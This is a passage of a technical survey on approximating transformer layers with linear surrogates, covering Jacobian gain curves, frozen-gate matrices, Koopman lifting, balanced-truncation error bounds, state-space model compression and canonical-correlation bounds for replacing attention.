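They tested the method on ten classification tasks, including film and product reviews, yes-or-no questions, toxic comments, and irony and hate speech on Twitter. For each task, they used one set of texts to find the concept directions, a second to compute the surrogates, and a third to measure the gains in the full model. They kept the order at 32 for all three model sizes.

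| Model | Blocks | Mean Spearman correlation | Mean Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The Spearman correlation compares only the ranking of the layers by gain, and the Pearson correlation measures how close the predicted and measured gains come to a straight-line relationship. Neither depends on scale, so if a surrogate predicted 0.162, 0.135 and 0.15 in the example above, both correlations would be 1 even though every prediction was ten times too small. On some tasks the gains rose almost steadily with depth, so simply ranking the layers by number could give a Spearman correlation near 1. Agreement between the predicted and measured gains is more informative on other tasks, where the gains had broad plateaus or dips.

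Nettasinghe and Joseph compare the average predicted curve over one set of prompts with the average measured response over another. This is a fair test of whether a task's typical gain curve applies to new texts, but it doesn't test whether the surrogate for one prompt predicts that prompt's own gains, which may vary around the average.

Averaging can hide much of a layer's nonlinearity. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) fitted a matrix and a constant to each layer step of Pythia-160M and estimated the share of the step that this fit misses. This nonlinear share was about 3% when Quemy averaged the stream over all positions followed by the same token before fitting. For individual states, it ranged from 2% to 25%, with a median of 17%.

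Nettasinghe and Joseph find the rise with model size their most surprising result. They suggest that greater width makes the Jacobians more stable, but say they have not proved this. The evidence comes from three sizes of one model family from 2019, and nearly all of the improvement occurs between the second and the third. Some tasks were already highly predictable in the smaller models, so the trend is clearest in the average.

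A high gain along a concept direction also doesn't guarantee successful steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its stream. The score is a projection of an internal vector, and it can rise without noticeably changing the text the model writes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) even treats strong amplification of small random pushes as a warning sign, because steering vectors then have unpredictable effects.

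### Why one readout needs only one dimension

Reducing a stream of 1,280 dimensions to order 32 is less impressive than it sounds, because the test measures only one number at the end of the network, and a single state dimension is always enough for one number.

Let w be the gradient of the final score with respect to the stream before a block, and w′ the gradient after it. By the chain rule, a small perturbation d satisfies

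w′ · (A·d) = w · d

The quantity w·d therefore stays the same from block to block. A surrogate can carry only this quantity and add w·v to it for each unit of push along the concept direction v. It then reproduces every gain for that prompt, up to linearisation error. This holds for any smooth network, trained or not. In the earlier example with two directions, the quantity to carry into the second block is the first component plus half the second, which gives the correct 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, gives w at every depth in one backward pass.

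Nettasinghe and Joseph's surrogate works under a harder condition, because they build its directions without the gradient of the score and use the same directions for all prompts of a task. Their result is evidence that pushes along a concept direction act mainly through a small set of directions that many prompts share, but not that 32 numbers can predict the whole final vector, from which the model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

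### Evidence from larger models

No one seems to have repeated the gain-curve test on larger models, but *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) examines the whole final vector. Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text and multiplied them together across the layers. The product describes how a small change at the first block affects the final vector.

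They summarised each matrix by its effective rank, a count of directions weighted by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The effective rank equals the full number of directions if the matrix amplifies them all equally, and falls towards one if a single direction dominates. In Llama, the last block had an effective rank of about 436 out of 4,096, while the product over all 32 blocks had an effective rank of 6.7. The figure for the product in Gemma was 5.9. In OLMo, the effective rank of the whole stack was about 326 before training and about 42 after, so training produces much of the concentration.

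This is better support for a low order than the gain curves, because it covers every output direction and comes from models about ten times the size of GPT-2 Large. But a low effective rank does not mean that directions have been lost, so Fernando and Guitchounts go too far in concluding that only about seven input directions in Llama survive to the end. A network that amplified one direction a hundredfold and passed the other 4,095 through unchanged would have an effective rank of about 20 without losing any direction. A surrogate with few dimensions could capture most of the amplified signal and still miss a weak signal that some behaviour depends on.

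A surrogate also has to stay accurate for pushes of a useful size, and whether it does can depend on their direction. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), pushes along directions fitted to the task stayed in a stable local range, while even small random pushes produced large responses of unstable sign. Gemma-4-31B left the linear range under random pushes, so a larger model does not always behave more linearly. Nettasinghe and Joseph tried push lengths from 0.01 to 0.5 and found high agreement over much of this range, but they pushed only along concept directions.

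Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) estimated the remainder directly in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They derived a bound on how far a steered model can drift from its reference path, given the constant K at each layer, and in ten runs of Gemma-2-2B the drift stayed below it at every layer. The bound is not guaranteed to hold for every input, because they took K from the largest value in a sample and an unusual input could exceed it. On Japanese prompts and on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the linearisation error grew and the bound became looser, though the actual drift remained stable.

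### Matrices that are exact for one input

A Jacobian predicts changes in the output, but *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes a different matrix, which reproduces the output itself. The method works because many activation functions multiply their input by a gate. Swish, for example, is x · sigmoid(x), where the gate sigmoid(x) is a number between 0 and 1. Golden runs the model on a prompt, records the value of every gate, and then treats these values as constants. Golden does the same with the attention weights and the number that normalisation divides by. Everything that remains is linear, so the model's output vector becomes a sum with one term per input token, and each term is a matrix times that token's initial vector.

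This matrix reproduces the output exactly, but the Jacobian better predicts how the output responds to small changes in the input. For example, Swish at an input of 2 has a gate of 0.881 and an output of 1.762, which the frozen-gate line y = 0.881x matches exactly. The true slope is higher, at 1.091, because the gate also opens further as the input grows. Multiplying the input by this slope gives 2.182, so the Jacobian needs an added constant to reproduce the output. But if the input rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the slope predicts, while the frozen gate predicts a rise of 0.088, about a fifth too little.

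The later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports relative errors below 10⁻¹³ for models up to Qwen 3 14B. The earlier one includes a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters. This precision confirms that Golden froze the right parts, but it doesn't measure how linear the model is, because for any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix y·xᵀ/‖x‖² turns x into y exactly, whatever function produced y.

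Golden's matrices are more useful than that one because they come from the model's own weights. They divide the output exactly among the input tokens, and their strongest directions often correspond to recognisable words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Qwen 3 14B predicts "only", and from about layer 25 on, the strongest directions decode to words such as "bridge", "highway", "exit" and "only". The matrices are also close to rank one. A measure similar to effective rank, taken for the first token of 100 short phrases, averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

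This account takes the gates and attention weights as given. A researcher can see how much each token contributed under those weights, but not why the model attended to one token more than another or what would have made a gate close. Answering those questions requires letting the frozen values change again. Golden also writes that the matrix will be "extremely different" a short distance from the original input, and the later version accordingly calls the models "pointwise" linear. Golden considers the neighbourhood around an input less important because real prompts consist of whole tokens and never fall between them, but a steering experiment moves the stream to such in-between points. Each new prompt also needs its own matrices, which took 20 seconds to compute for eight tokens in the 14-billion-parameter model.

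### Static Gramians in toy networks

In *From Black-Box to White-Box*, Moon (2025) applies local linearisation to two feedforward networks, with four and six hidden neurons. Moon treats all the hidden neurons together as the state and computes how strongly each reacts to the input and affects the output. Control engineers collect such sensitivities in two matrices, the controllability and observability Gramians. In the smaller network, at an input of 0.5, the first-layer neurons change by 0.74 and −0.24 per unit of input, and the second-layer neurons by 0.46 and 0.07. At inputs where the activation functions saturate, these sensitivities fall and different neurons become dominant, so a ranking of neurons at one input may not hold at another.

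Moon's Gramians are static, meaning the matrix that would carry the state from one step to the next is zero. The whole network becomes a single step, and its layers no longer correspond to successive points in time. As a result, the first-layer neurons get an observability of zero, although the output depends on the input only through them. The Hankel singular values, which rank internal directions by how strongly they link input to output, also reduce to the singular values of the network's overall Jacobian. Any two networks with the same overall Jacobian would get the same values, however their hidden layers worked. Moon offers the method as a starting point for others to extend to language models, and the toy results don't yet show what results it would give there.

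### Why local accuracy does not make a layer replaceable

As in the ReLU example, a line that is exact near one input can fail elsewhere. If a layer computes the absolute value of its input, the prompt-specific surrogate for any nonzero input is exact around that input. But for inputs spread evenly between −4 and 4, the best single line is flat and explains none of the variance. A fixed surrogate can be exact only if the Jacobian is the same at every input. Whether one matrix can replace a layer, or the layer is linear only around a given prompt, therefore depends on how much the Jacobian varies between prompts.

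Skifstad and colleagues measured this variation because they wanted to compute Jacobians once and reuse them. They sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored, from zero to one, how much each pair's strongest output directions overlap. For unrelated prompts, the overlap reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. They saw similar patterns in Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters.

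However, the score compares only the directions and strengths of the Jacobians' outputs, not which inputs produce them. Two Jacobians could respond to entirely different inputs and still score 1 if their outputs had the same directions and strengths. Two prompts with high overlap may therefore need quite different surrogates.

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted a single matrix for each of 57 exam subjects to the steps between all 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B, using 100 prompts. Each matrix therefore covered more than one prompt but much less than all text. It explained about 99% of the next layer's stream in the interior of the network, 73% at the last step and nothing at the first. Because these scores cover the whole stream, a comparison with copying the input is more informative. On five subjects, the matrix had an average relative error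 of 19% over all steps, compared with 24.5% for copying. Kayal and Dashti gave the matrix the true state before every step, so its errors could not accumulate as they would in a model that used the matrix in place of its layers.

Showing that a layer is replaceable would require taking the matrix from some prompts, running the model with it on others, and measuring the loss. Golden's steering experiment comes closest to this test. It computed the frozen-gate matrices of an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied them to other prompts, and blended the result with the layer's normal output. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The matrices carried over the topic of the old prompt, whereas a true replacement would have left the model's answer to the new prompt unchanged.

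## The view that control theory can bound the error of a smaller model

Researchers have to test a transformer's surrogate to find out how accurate it is, and a test covers only the inputs they try. For many engineering systems, control theory provides a formula that bounds a smaller model's error on every possible input, before anyone has run that model. Such a formula would be very useful to auditors because it would also cover prompts that nobody has thought of trying. But the theory was developed for linear systems, and it is hard to put a transformer into linear form without introducing errors that the formula leaves out.

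### Linear systems and their Gramians

Reduced-order modelling starts from a system with an input u, an output y and an internal state x. The state might be the list of temperatures and concentrations inside a catalytic converter. In a linear state-space system, three matrices determine what happens from step k to step k+1:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

y(k) = C·x(k)

The length of x is the order of the system. The aim is to find a system of lower order that gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs.

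A direction in the state can be dispensable because inputs hardly move it, or because it hardly affects the output. Engineers measure these two properties with the controllability Gramian P and the observability Gramian Q:

P = BBᵀ + A·BBᵀ·Aᵀ + A²·BBᵀ·(Aᵀ)² + …

Q = CᵀC + Aᵀ·CᵀC·A + (Aᵀ)²·CᵀC·A² + …

P is large in directions where a small input can move the state far. Q measures how much a state affects later outputs. If the system starts in state x and receives no further input, its squared outputs add up to xᵀQx.

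Neither P nor Q is enough alone, because both depend on the units in which the state is measured. For example, a system might have a single state, with A = 0.5, B = 10 and C = 0.01. The input moves the state a long way, so P is 10²/(1 − 0.5²), or about 133. The output hardly reflects the state, so Q is only about 0.00013. If we measure the state in units a hundred times larger, B becomes 0.1 and C becomes 1, so P falls to 0.013 and Q rises to 1.33. The system behaves as before, and the product of P and Q is unchanged. The square root of that product, 0.133, is the system's Hankel singular value. Under principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, this state would count as important in the old units and unimportant in the new ones.

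A system with several states has one Hankel singular value per state. These values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ, and they too do not depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Balanced truncation and its error bound

Balanced truncation first changes the coordinates so that P and Q become the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal. Each state is then exactly as easy to reach as it is to observe. The engineer keeps the states with the largest values and deletes the rest, along with their rows and columns in A, B and C. The output error of the reduced system is at most

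2 × (sum of the discarded Hankel singular values)

times the size of the input, where size means the square root of the sum of squares over all steps.

Suppose a system has the values 5, 1, 0.02 and 0.01. If we keep two states, the bound is 2 × (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.06, so for any input of size 1 the outputs of the full and reduced systems differ by at most 0.06. The full system's largest response to such an input is at least 5, so the error is at most about 1% of that response. Keeping only one state would raise the bound to 2.06. No system with two states can have a worst-case error below 0.02, the largest discarded value, so balanced truncation comes within a factor of three of the best possible result here.

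Sandberg and Rantzer (2004), in *Balanced Truncation of Linear Time-Varying Systems*, describe the bound as standard material in robust control courses. Engineers began using balanced truncation for model reduction in 1981, and proofs of the error bound followed in 1984.

### How a transformer breaks the assumptions

The bound holds for a system that is linear, stable and the same at every step, and it compares two systems that receive the same input. None of these conditions holds when the steps are a transformer's layers and the state is the residual stream.

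A transformer is not linear, so someone has to replace it with a linear surrogate before computing any Gramians. The total error then has two parts:

error of the reduced model ≤ error of the surrogate + error of reducing the surrogate

Balanced truncation bounds only the error added by reducing the surrogate to a smaller model. If the surrogate misses a tenth of what a layer does, a guarantee of 0.06 for the reduction doesn't cover that tenth.

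A system is stable if the effect of an input fades once the input stops, which requires every eigenvalue of A to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. The residual connection makes this condition harder to meet, because a block that added nothing would have the identity matrix as its A. All the eigenvalues would then equal 1, and the sums that define P and Q would grow without limit. Real blocks tend to increase the length of the residual stream vector. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, found that this length grew by a factor of 4.3 over the layers they analysed in GPT-2 Small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

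The layers also have different weights, whereas the powers of A in the Gramians come from multiplying the state by the same matrix at every step.

The bound requires the original and reduced models to receive the same input. This condition fails if we count what attention brings in from other tokens as input. Attention computes its output from the stream, so a reduced model that changes the stream also changes its own later inputs. The bound does not limit how far apart this feedback can drive the two models.

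*Rethinking Compression* (Chavan, Lele and Gupta, 2023) used the term "reduced-order modelling" for a method of compressing language models that lacks this guarantee. The method works layer by layer, finding a low-rank decomposition of each layer's output features and rewriting the weights to match. This lowers the rank of individual matrices but not the order of the model.

### Bounds for systems that change at every step

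Later versions of the theorem remove two of these obstacles, the requirements of stability and identical steps. *Error-bounds for balanced model-reduction of linear time-varying systems* (Lall and Beck, 2003) extends the "twice the sum of the tail" formula to systems whose matrices change from step to step. Sandberg and Rantzer derived similar bounds with simpler calculations and for a finite number of steps.

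In these versions, every step k has its own matrices and its own pair of Gramians. We compute P forwards from the first step and Q backwards from the last:

P(k+1) = A(k)·P(k)·A(k)ᵀ + B(k)·B(k)ᵀ

Q(k) = A(k)ᵀ·Q(k+1)·A(k) + C(k)ᵀ·C(k)

The system does not have to be stable, because nothing can grow without limit in finitely many steps. Each step has its own singular values, and the reduced model may keep a different number of states at each. For a transformer, the reduced model might carry 200 numbers between two middle layers and 30 between two late ones, and there would be a bound on its total error.

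The bound is looser when a discarded singular value both rises and falls with depth. If the value only rises or only falls, it adds twice its maximum to the bound, much as in the classical case. Otherwise, every rise after a fall multiplies its contribution by the ratio of the new peak to the trough before it. A value that falls from 0.02 to 0.005 and climbs back to 0.02 would add 2 × 0.02 × 4 = 0.16 instead of 0.04. Sandberg and Rantzer recommend splitting the steps at the trough and adding the bounds for the two parts, which gives 0.08 here. *LTV Model Reduction With Upper Error Bounds* (Helmersson, 2009) addresses the same problem by transforming the singular values until those to be removed are equal and constant.

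Even with a fixed A, the bound is more complicated when the system runs for only a few steps. *Numerical computation and new output bounds for time-limited balanced truncation* (2019) treats systems that run for a limited time. Its bound has one term proportional to the largest discarded singular value and others that come from the time limit, so small discarded values alone do not guarantee a small error.

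Sandberg and Rantzer tried their method on a diesel exhaust catalyst, a problem with some resemblance to a transformer. Their model consisted of 28 nonlinear differential equations. They dropped four states that did not matter for the chosen input and output, and linearised the rest around one run with three pulses of added fuel. A model with a single state reproduced the resulting 24-state linear system almost exactly, and in a test the error was of the same order of magnitude as the theoretical bounds. But this error was measured against the linear system, and the bounds did not cover the difference between the linear system and the nonlinear model, or runs with a different pattern of pulses.

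A prompt-specific surrogate is a chain of different matrices that holds near one run of the network, so it has the same form as the linearised catalyst. The time-varying theorems therefore apply to it, with the same limitation. They bound the error introduced by reducing the chain of Jacobians, and the bound has to be recomputed for each new prompt.

The result also depends on what we count as output. If the output is one concept score at the end of the network, Q(k) has rank one at every layer and only one singular value is nonzero, so one state dimension is enough for that score. Many more singular values can be nonzero if the output is the whole final vector.

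Sandberg and Rantzer say the main drawback of their method for high-order systems is the computation needed to find the Gramians. For a stream 4,096 numbers wide, each Gramian has almost 17 million entries. Current hardware can handle the recursion over a few dozen layers, but the recursion also needs the full Jacobian of every block for every prompt of interest.

### Koopman lifting

Dhor and Chen instead describe the nonlinear system with additional coordinates in which it becomes linear or nearly linear. This is called Koopman lifting, after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who introduced the idea in 1931.

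In some cases it works perfectly. Consider a system with two states that follow the rules

x₁ → 0.5·x₁

x₂ → 0.8·x₂ + x₁²

The square makes the system nonlinear. Now add a third coordinate z = x₁². Because x₁ halves at every step, z shrinks to a quarter, so the rules become

x₁ → 0.5·x₁

x₂ → 0.8·x₂ + z

z → 0.25·z

These are linear and describe the original system exactly for all starting values. The method requires finding a closed set of functions, meaning that one step of the system turns each function in the set into a linear combination of functions in the set. For most nonlinear systems, no finite closed set is known, so researchers use an approximate one.

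Dhor and Chen apply the method to the stream x at one token position. They treat the output of attention, u, as an input from outside and the MLP as the system's own dynamics, so that a block computes

new x = (x + u) + MLP(Norm(x + u))

They then choose a dictionary Ψ of functions of the stream, 32 of them in most tests. Some are the directions in which the stream varies most, and others are waves along random directions, known as random Fourier features. Finally, they run the model on Wikipedia text and use least squares to find the A and B for which

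Ψ(new x) ≈ A·Ψ(x) + B·u

The result is a fixed surrogate in lifted coordinates, and its error is substantial. At the middle layer, the part of the lifted vector that A and B do not predict averages 30% of the vector's length in GPT-2 Small, 18% in Gemma-2-2B and 15% in Qwen3-8B-Base. These correspond to about 9%, 3% and 2% of the squared length.

More data or a richer dictionary can't bring this error to zero as long as the surrogate has this form. Attention's output is added to the stream before the MLP acts on it, so the MLP mixes the two nonlinearly. Suppose that it simply squared its input. Then

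(x + u)² = x² + 2xu + u²

A dictionary that contains x² can represent the first term. But 2xu is a product of state and input, and u² is not linear in the input, so neither A·Ψ(x) nor B·u can produce these terms. More generally, if x and u can vary independently and the dictionary includes the stream's own coordinates, the equation can hold exactly only if the block is linear in x + u.

### A bound weighted by typical attention outputs

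Once they have a linear system, Dhor and Chen can apply balanced truncation to it. They also improve the classical bound, which allows for the worst input in any direction. Attention outputs vary much more in some directions than in others, so they compute the covariance matrix G of the attention outputs on their calibration text and replace B·Bᵀ in the controllability Gramian with B·G·Bᵀ. States that only unusual attention outputs can reach then get small singular values. The error is still at most twice the sum of the discarded singular values, but they now measure the size of an input in standard deviations of typical attention output.

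How much this helps depends on how unevenly the attention outputs are spread. Dhor and Chen measure this with an effective rank, which they define as the total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction. (Fernando and Guitchounts used the same term for a different formula.) For Qwen3-8B-Base, the effective rank would be 4,096 if all directions varied equally, but Dhor and Chen measured 10.8. They estimate that this reduces the bound to about √(10.8/4,096), or roughly a twentieth, of its classical value.

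An effective rank of 10.8 means that the strongest direction has 1/10.8, or about 9%, of the total variance. The other 91% could lie in ten further directions or be spread thinly over the remaining 4,095, so attention may write into more than eleven directions.

The estimate of a twentieth is also optimistic. Dhor and Chen derive it for generic systems with a particular pattern of variances, and a system that responded only to the strongest attention direction would gain nothing from the weighting. In their experiments, they fitted B only to the 64 strongest of the attention output's 4,096 directions, because fitting all of them would have left too little data per coefficient. With 64 directions, the same formula gives a factor between 0.13 and 0.41.

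The weighting also has a drawback for auditors. The guarantee is tight for text that resembles the calibration data but loose for the unusual inputs that auditors worry about most. Suppose that attention outputs normally have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, and an unusual prompt produces an output of length 1 there. That output counts as 100 standard deviations, so a bound of 0.06 permits an error of 6.

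Dhor and Chen did not evaluate the bound on any model. They report the effective rank, which is the basis for expecting a tight bound, but not the singular values of the weighted system or the error of a truncated system. The bound also excludes the error from lifting, the step that maps a stream of 4,096 numbers to 32 coordinates that predict one another imperfectly. It would cover only the reduction from those 32 coordinates to, say, eight.

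Their other measurements show that the models don't meet the theorem's conditions. They fitted a separate A at each layer and found that the eigenvalues of neighbouring layers differed by 3 to 12 times as much as sampling noise could explain. A single A for all layers predicted the next state less accurately than the separate ones.

| Model | Prediction error, separate A per layer | Prediction error, one A for all layers |
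|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.263 | 0.433 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.326 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.244 | 0.291 |

However, the Gramians in the bound are sums over infinitely many steps that all use the same matrix A, so a bound computed from the matrix for layer 18 of Qwen would apply to a network that repeats layer 18 forever.

The stability condition also fails, because the lifted model has eigenvalues above 1, which make the infinite sums diverge. When Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the stream's length to the dictionary, the largest growing eigenvalue was 1.137 in GPT-2 Small, 1.107 in Gemma and 1.291 in Qwen. These values are within a few percent of the growth per layer that Dhor and Chen measured directly, so the lifted model does capture something real about the network. They suggest stabilizing A by multiplying it by a small enough damping factor, but this makes the error bound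 larger. For an eigenvalue of 1.291, the factor has to be below 0.775, and undoing the damping after ten layers multiplies the error by about 13.

Dhor and Chen call treating attention as an outside input the "sharpest open modelling question" in their framework. The stream at the token explains only 8% to 22% of the variance in attention's output, but the best-matched pair of directions, one in the lifted state and one in the attention output, has a correlation of 0.82 to 0.96. When they removed the part of the attention output that the state could predict and fitted the system again, the eigenvalues moved by 5 to 9 times the sampling noise. Two defensible ways of setting up the problem therefore give different linear systems, each of which would have its own error bound.

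### Koopman modes and principal components

Dhor and Chen also tested whether the lifted system helps to explain indirect-object identification, a well-studied behaviour in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured its preference for the right name as the difference between the two names' scores, which averaged 3.23 over 4,096 prompts. They then removed a few directions from the stream at layer 9 and measured how much of the preference disappeared. Some of these directions were principal components, and others were Koopman modes, which are eigenvectors of A translated back into the stream.

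| Directions removed | Preference lost, 8 directions | Preference lost, 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Koopman modes | 25% | 41% |
| Random directions | 7% or less | 7% or less |

The modes matter more than random directions, but ordinary principal components locate the behaviour much better than the modes do. The choice of modes was also unstable. When Dhor and Chen repeated the selection on different samples of text, the median agreement between the sets of 16 modes was only 0.29 out of 1.

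Dhor and Chen selected the modes by how much each appeared to contribute to the behaviour, not by their Hankel singular values. The experiment therefore does not test balanced truncation, and that method's error bound does not apply to the selected set. The states with the largest Hankel singular values might have done better or worse.

Dhor and Chen explain the result with a theorem. Principal components, the directions in which the stream varies most, are always at right angles to one another. The eigenvectors of a matrix are at right angles only if the matrix is what is called normal. If A is not normal, the principal components cannot all be eigenvectors of A. The condition number of the eigenvectors measures how far they are from right angles, and is 1 for a normal matrix. They measured it at 79 in GPT-2 Small, 38 in Gemma and 495 in Qwen. The theorem assumes a stable system with random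 inputs, so it explains the mismatch in outline but does not predict the figures in the table.

If principal components describe one layer's contents and modes describe what passes between layers, the advantage of principal components should shrink over longer distances. Dhor and Chen tested this by predicting the stream several layers later from a few directions. On a scale from 0 for the best possible choice of directions to 1 for a random choice, the advantage of principal components over the modes shrank from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead, but the modes never did better.

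Dhor and Chen's central claim is that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". The identifiable object is the set of eigenvalues of A. They prove that, under their assumptions, repeated estimates of these eigenvalues agree more closely as calibration data grows. The disagreement shrank at the predicted rate in Qwen, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, but more slowly in the two smaller models. They regard the eigenvalues as a fingerprint of a model, but say they do not certify that anyone can interpret the model or that its behaviour is robust.

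Even using eigenvalues as a fingerprint for a model requires care. Dhor and Chen proposed that two models with matching eigenvalues compute in equivalent ways. As a control, they compared copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random starting weights, and every pair counted as distinct under their criterion.

### Where the layers really are linear systems

Error bounds have been of more practical use in deep state-space models, which process sequences without attention. Each layer contains an actual linear state-space system that runs along the sequence, so each step moves to the next token rather than the next layer. Nonlinear operations come only after this linear system. The matrices are the same at every token, and the design keeps the eigenvalues of A below 1 in absolute value, so the conditions of the classical theory hold by construction within a layer.

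Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error*, derived a bound for a whole stack of such layers, including the nonlinear parts. In their models, each linear system is followed by a quadratic function, a residual connection and normalisation. The bound has the form

output error ≤ constant × sum over layers of (weight of the layer × error of its reduced system)

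A layer's weight is the product of the largest factors by which its own normalisation and all later layers can amplify an error. In Sakamoto and Sato's setting, none of these factors is below 1, so the first layer has the largest weight. They conclude that a compressed model should keep more states in its early layers.

They tested this on a four-layer model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows its accuracy after balanced truncation, without retraining.

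| States kept in layers 1 to 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 128, 128, 128, 128 (original) | 86.7% |
| 96, 48, 36, 12 | 86.7% |
| 64, 32, 24, 8 | 86.3% |
| 32, 16, 12, 4 | 82.1% |
| 16, 16, 16, 16 | 76.2% |

The two smallest models have the same number of parameters, but the one with more states in its early layers is six percentage points more accurate. The model with 96 states in its first layer has 60% fewer parameters than the original and is just as accurate. Sakamoto and Sato also developed an optimisation method that adjusts the reduced systems further, but it made little difference to these results, and most of the benefit came from choosing how many states to keep in each layer.

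The rule also helped in an eight-layer language model with 256 states per layer and a perplexity of 42.1 on Wikipedia text. Keeping 160 states in every layer raised perplexity to 43.8, while distributing the same total from 192 in the first layer down to 128 in the last raised it only to 42.9. Keeping only 96 states per layer raised it to 112, an increase Sakamoto and Sato attribute to errors that accumulate during next-token prediction.

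The bound is far too loose to predict the error, and Sakamoto and Sato call it highly conservative. Normalisation is the main reason. It can greatly magnify a tiny error in a vector with almost no variation, limited only by a small constant added to the variance to prevent division by zero. If the constant is 0.00001, a common choice, the largest possible magnification is about 316. Over four layers in a row, that becomes 316⁴, or about ten billion. Real vectors are nowhere near this worst case. In a separate comparison of several reduced models, the bound fell faster than the measured errors, but they fell together, so the bound can help rank ways of distributing the states.

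Sakamoto and Sato note that the same argument works for other state-space models whose nonlinear parts have limited amplification. It is less clear that the rule about early layers applies to transformers. It fits Balogh's results for Pythia-2.8B, where replacing the first MLP degraded the model most, but not those for GPT-2 Medium and Large, where replacing late MLPs did. A worst-case bound gives early layers the most weight because it assumes that every later layer amplifies an error as much as it can. In a trained network, later layers may also shrink an error, and a late layer may be much harder to approximate than an early one.

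## The view that a statistical bound can choose which layers to replace

Erdogan and colleagues' method, Neural Block Linearization, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses an error bound to decide which attention parts to replace with linear surrogates. The bound limits only a surrogate's average error on the calibration data. This is a weaker guarantee than control theorists get from balanced truncation, which limits a reduced model's error on every possible input. An engineer can compute the bound from the same covariances as the surrogate, and so rank all of a model's attention parts without fine-tuning the model or testing any altered version.

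Attention is a good candidate for replacement because it needs more computation and memory as the text gets longer. For each new token, an attention part compares that token with all the earlier ones, and the model has to keep vectors for every earlier token in memory. A linear surrogate uses only the current token's vector, so it needs neither the comparisons nor the stored vectors.

### Canonical correlations

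The surrogate is the least-squares fit described earlier, which statisticians call the linear minimum mean squared error estimator. Even the best linear map may approximate a layer poorly, and Erdogan and colleagues use canonical correlations to estimate how large the error is.

To find the first canonical correlation, we look for a weighted sum of the input coordinates and a weighted sum of the output coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible. We then look for the most strongly correlated pair among the sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. A stream 4,096 numbers wide gives 4,096 correlations, each between 0 and 1. In practice, a computer finds them all at once as the singular values of

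K = Cov(y, y)^(−1/2) · Cov(y, x) · Cov(x, x)^(−1/2)

The outer factors rescale the inputs and outputs so that every direction has variance 1. The correlations, like Hankel singular values, therefore do not depend on the units of measurement.

Suppose a layer has two independent inputs, each with variance 1. Its first output is twice the first input, and its second output is the second input plus unpredictable noise with variance 1. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0.71. A linear map can predict the first output perfectly and half the variance of the second. In general, a canonical correlation of ρ leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of that component's variance unexplained.

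Erdogan and colleagues prove that these shares limit the surrogate's error:

normalised error ≤ sum over i of (1 − ρᵢ²)

In the example, the sum is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The algorithm computes this sum for every attention part, ranks the parts, and replaces those with the lowest sums. The engineer chooses only how many to replace.

The calculation needs little compute by the standards of model compression. With 256 samples of 2,048 tokens, it takes under 30 minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 32 attention parts and a stream 4,096 wide. That sample gives about 128 tokens for each coefficient used to predict an output coordinate, compared with two in Salfati's experiment on Mistral, so overfitting should be a much smaller problem. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the estimated time is about 13 hours on two processors.

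### How loose the bound is

The exact error follows from the same quantities. The least-squares fit leaves an error with covariance

Cov(y, y)^(1/2) · (I − K·Kᵀ) · Cov(y, y)^(1/2)

and the mean squared error is the trace of this matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. Let vᵢ be the variance that the i-th canonical component contributes to the output, and V the total variance, which is the sum of all the vᵢ. Expanding the trace gives

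normalised error = sum over i of (vᵢ / V) · (1 − ρᵢ²)

The exact error is therefore a weighted average of the terms that the bound adds up. The weights vᵢ/V sum to one, and replacing each with 1 gives the theorem's bound. In the example with two outputs, the variances are 4 and 2, so the exact error is 2/6 × 0.5, or about 0.17, while the bound is 0.5.

With thousands of directions, the bound can be far larger than the exact error. If all 4,096 correlations are 0.99, every term is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. The exact error is the average of these terms, about 0.02, while the bound is their sum, about 81.5. A bound above 1 gives no information about the size of the error, because the normalised error of a least-squares fit cannot exceed 1 on its own calibration data. If the correlations are all equal, they must exceed 0.99987 for the bound to fall below 1.

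The bound can still rank layers. If every component had the same variance, the sum would be exactly 4,096 times the error, and both would put the layers in the same order. With unequal variances, the order can change:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the two output components | 99 and 1 | 50 and 50 |
| Share of each that a matrix can predict | 99% and 0% | 60% and 60% |
| Exact normalised error | 0.02 | 0.40 |
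| Bound | 1.01 | 0.80 |

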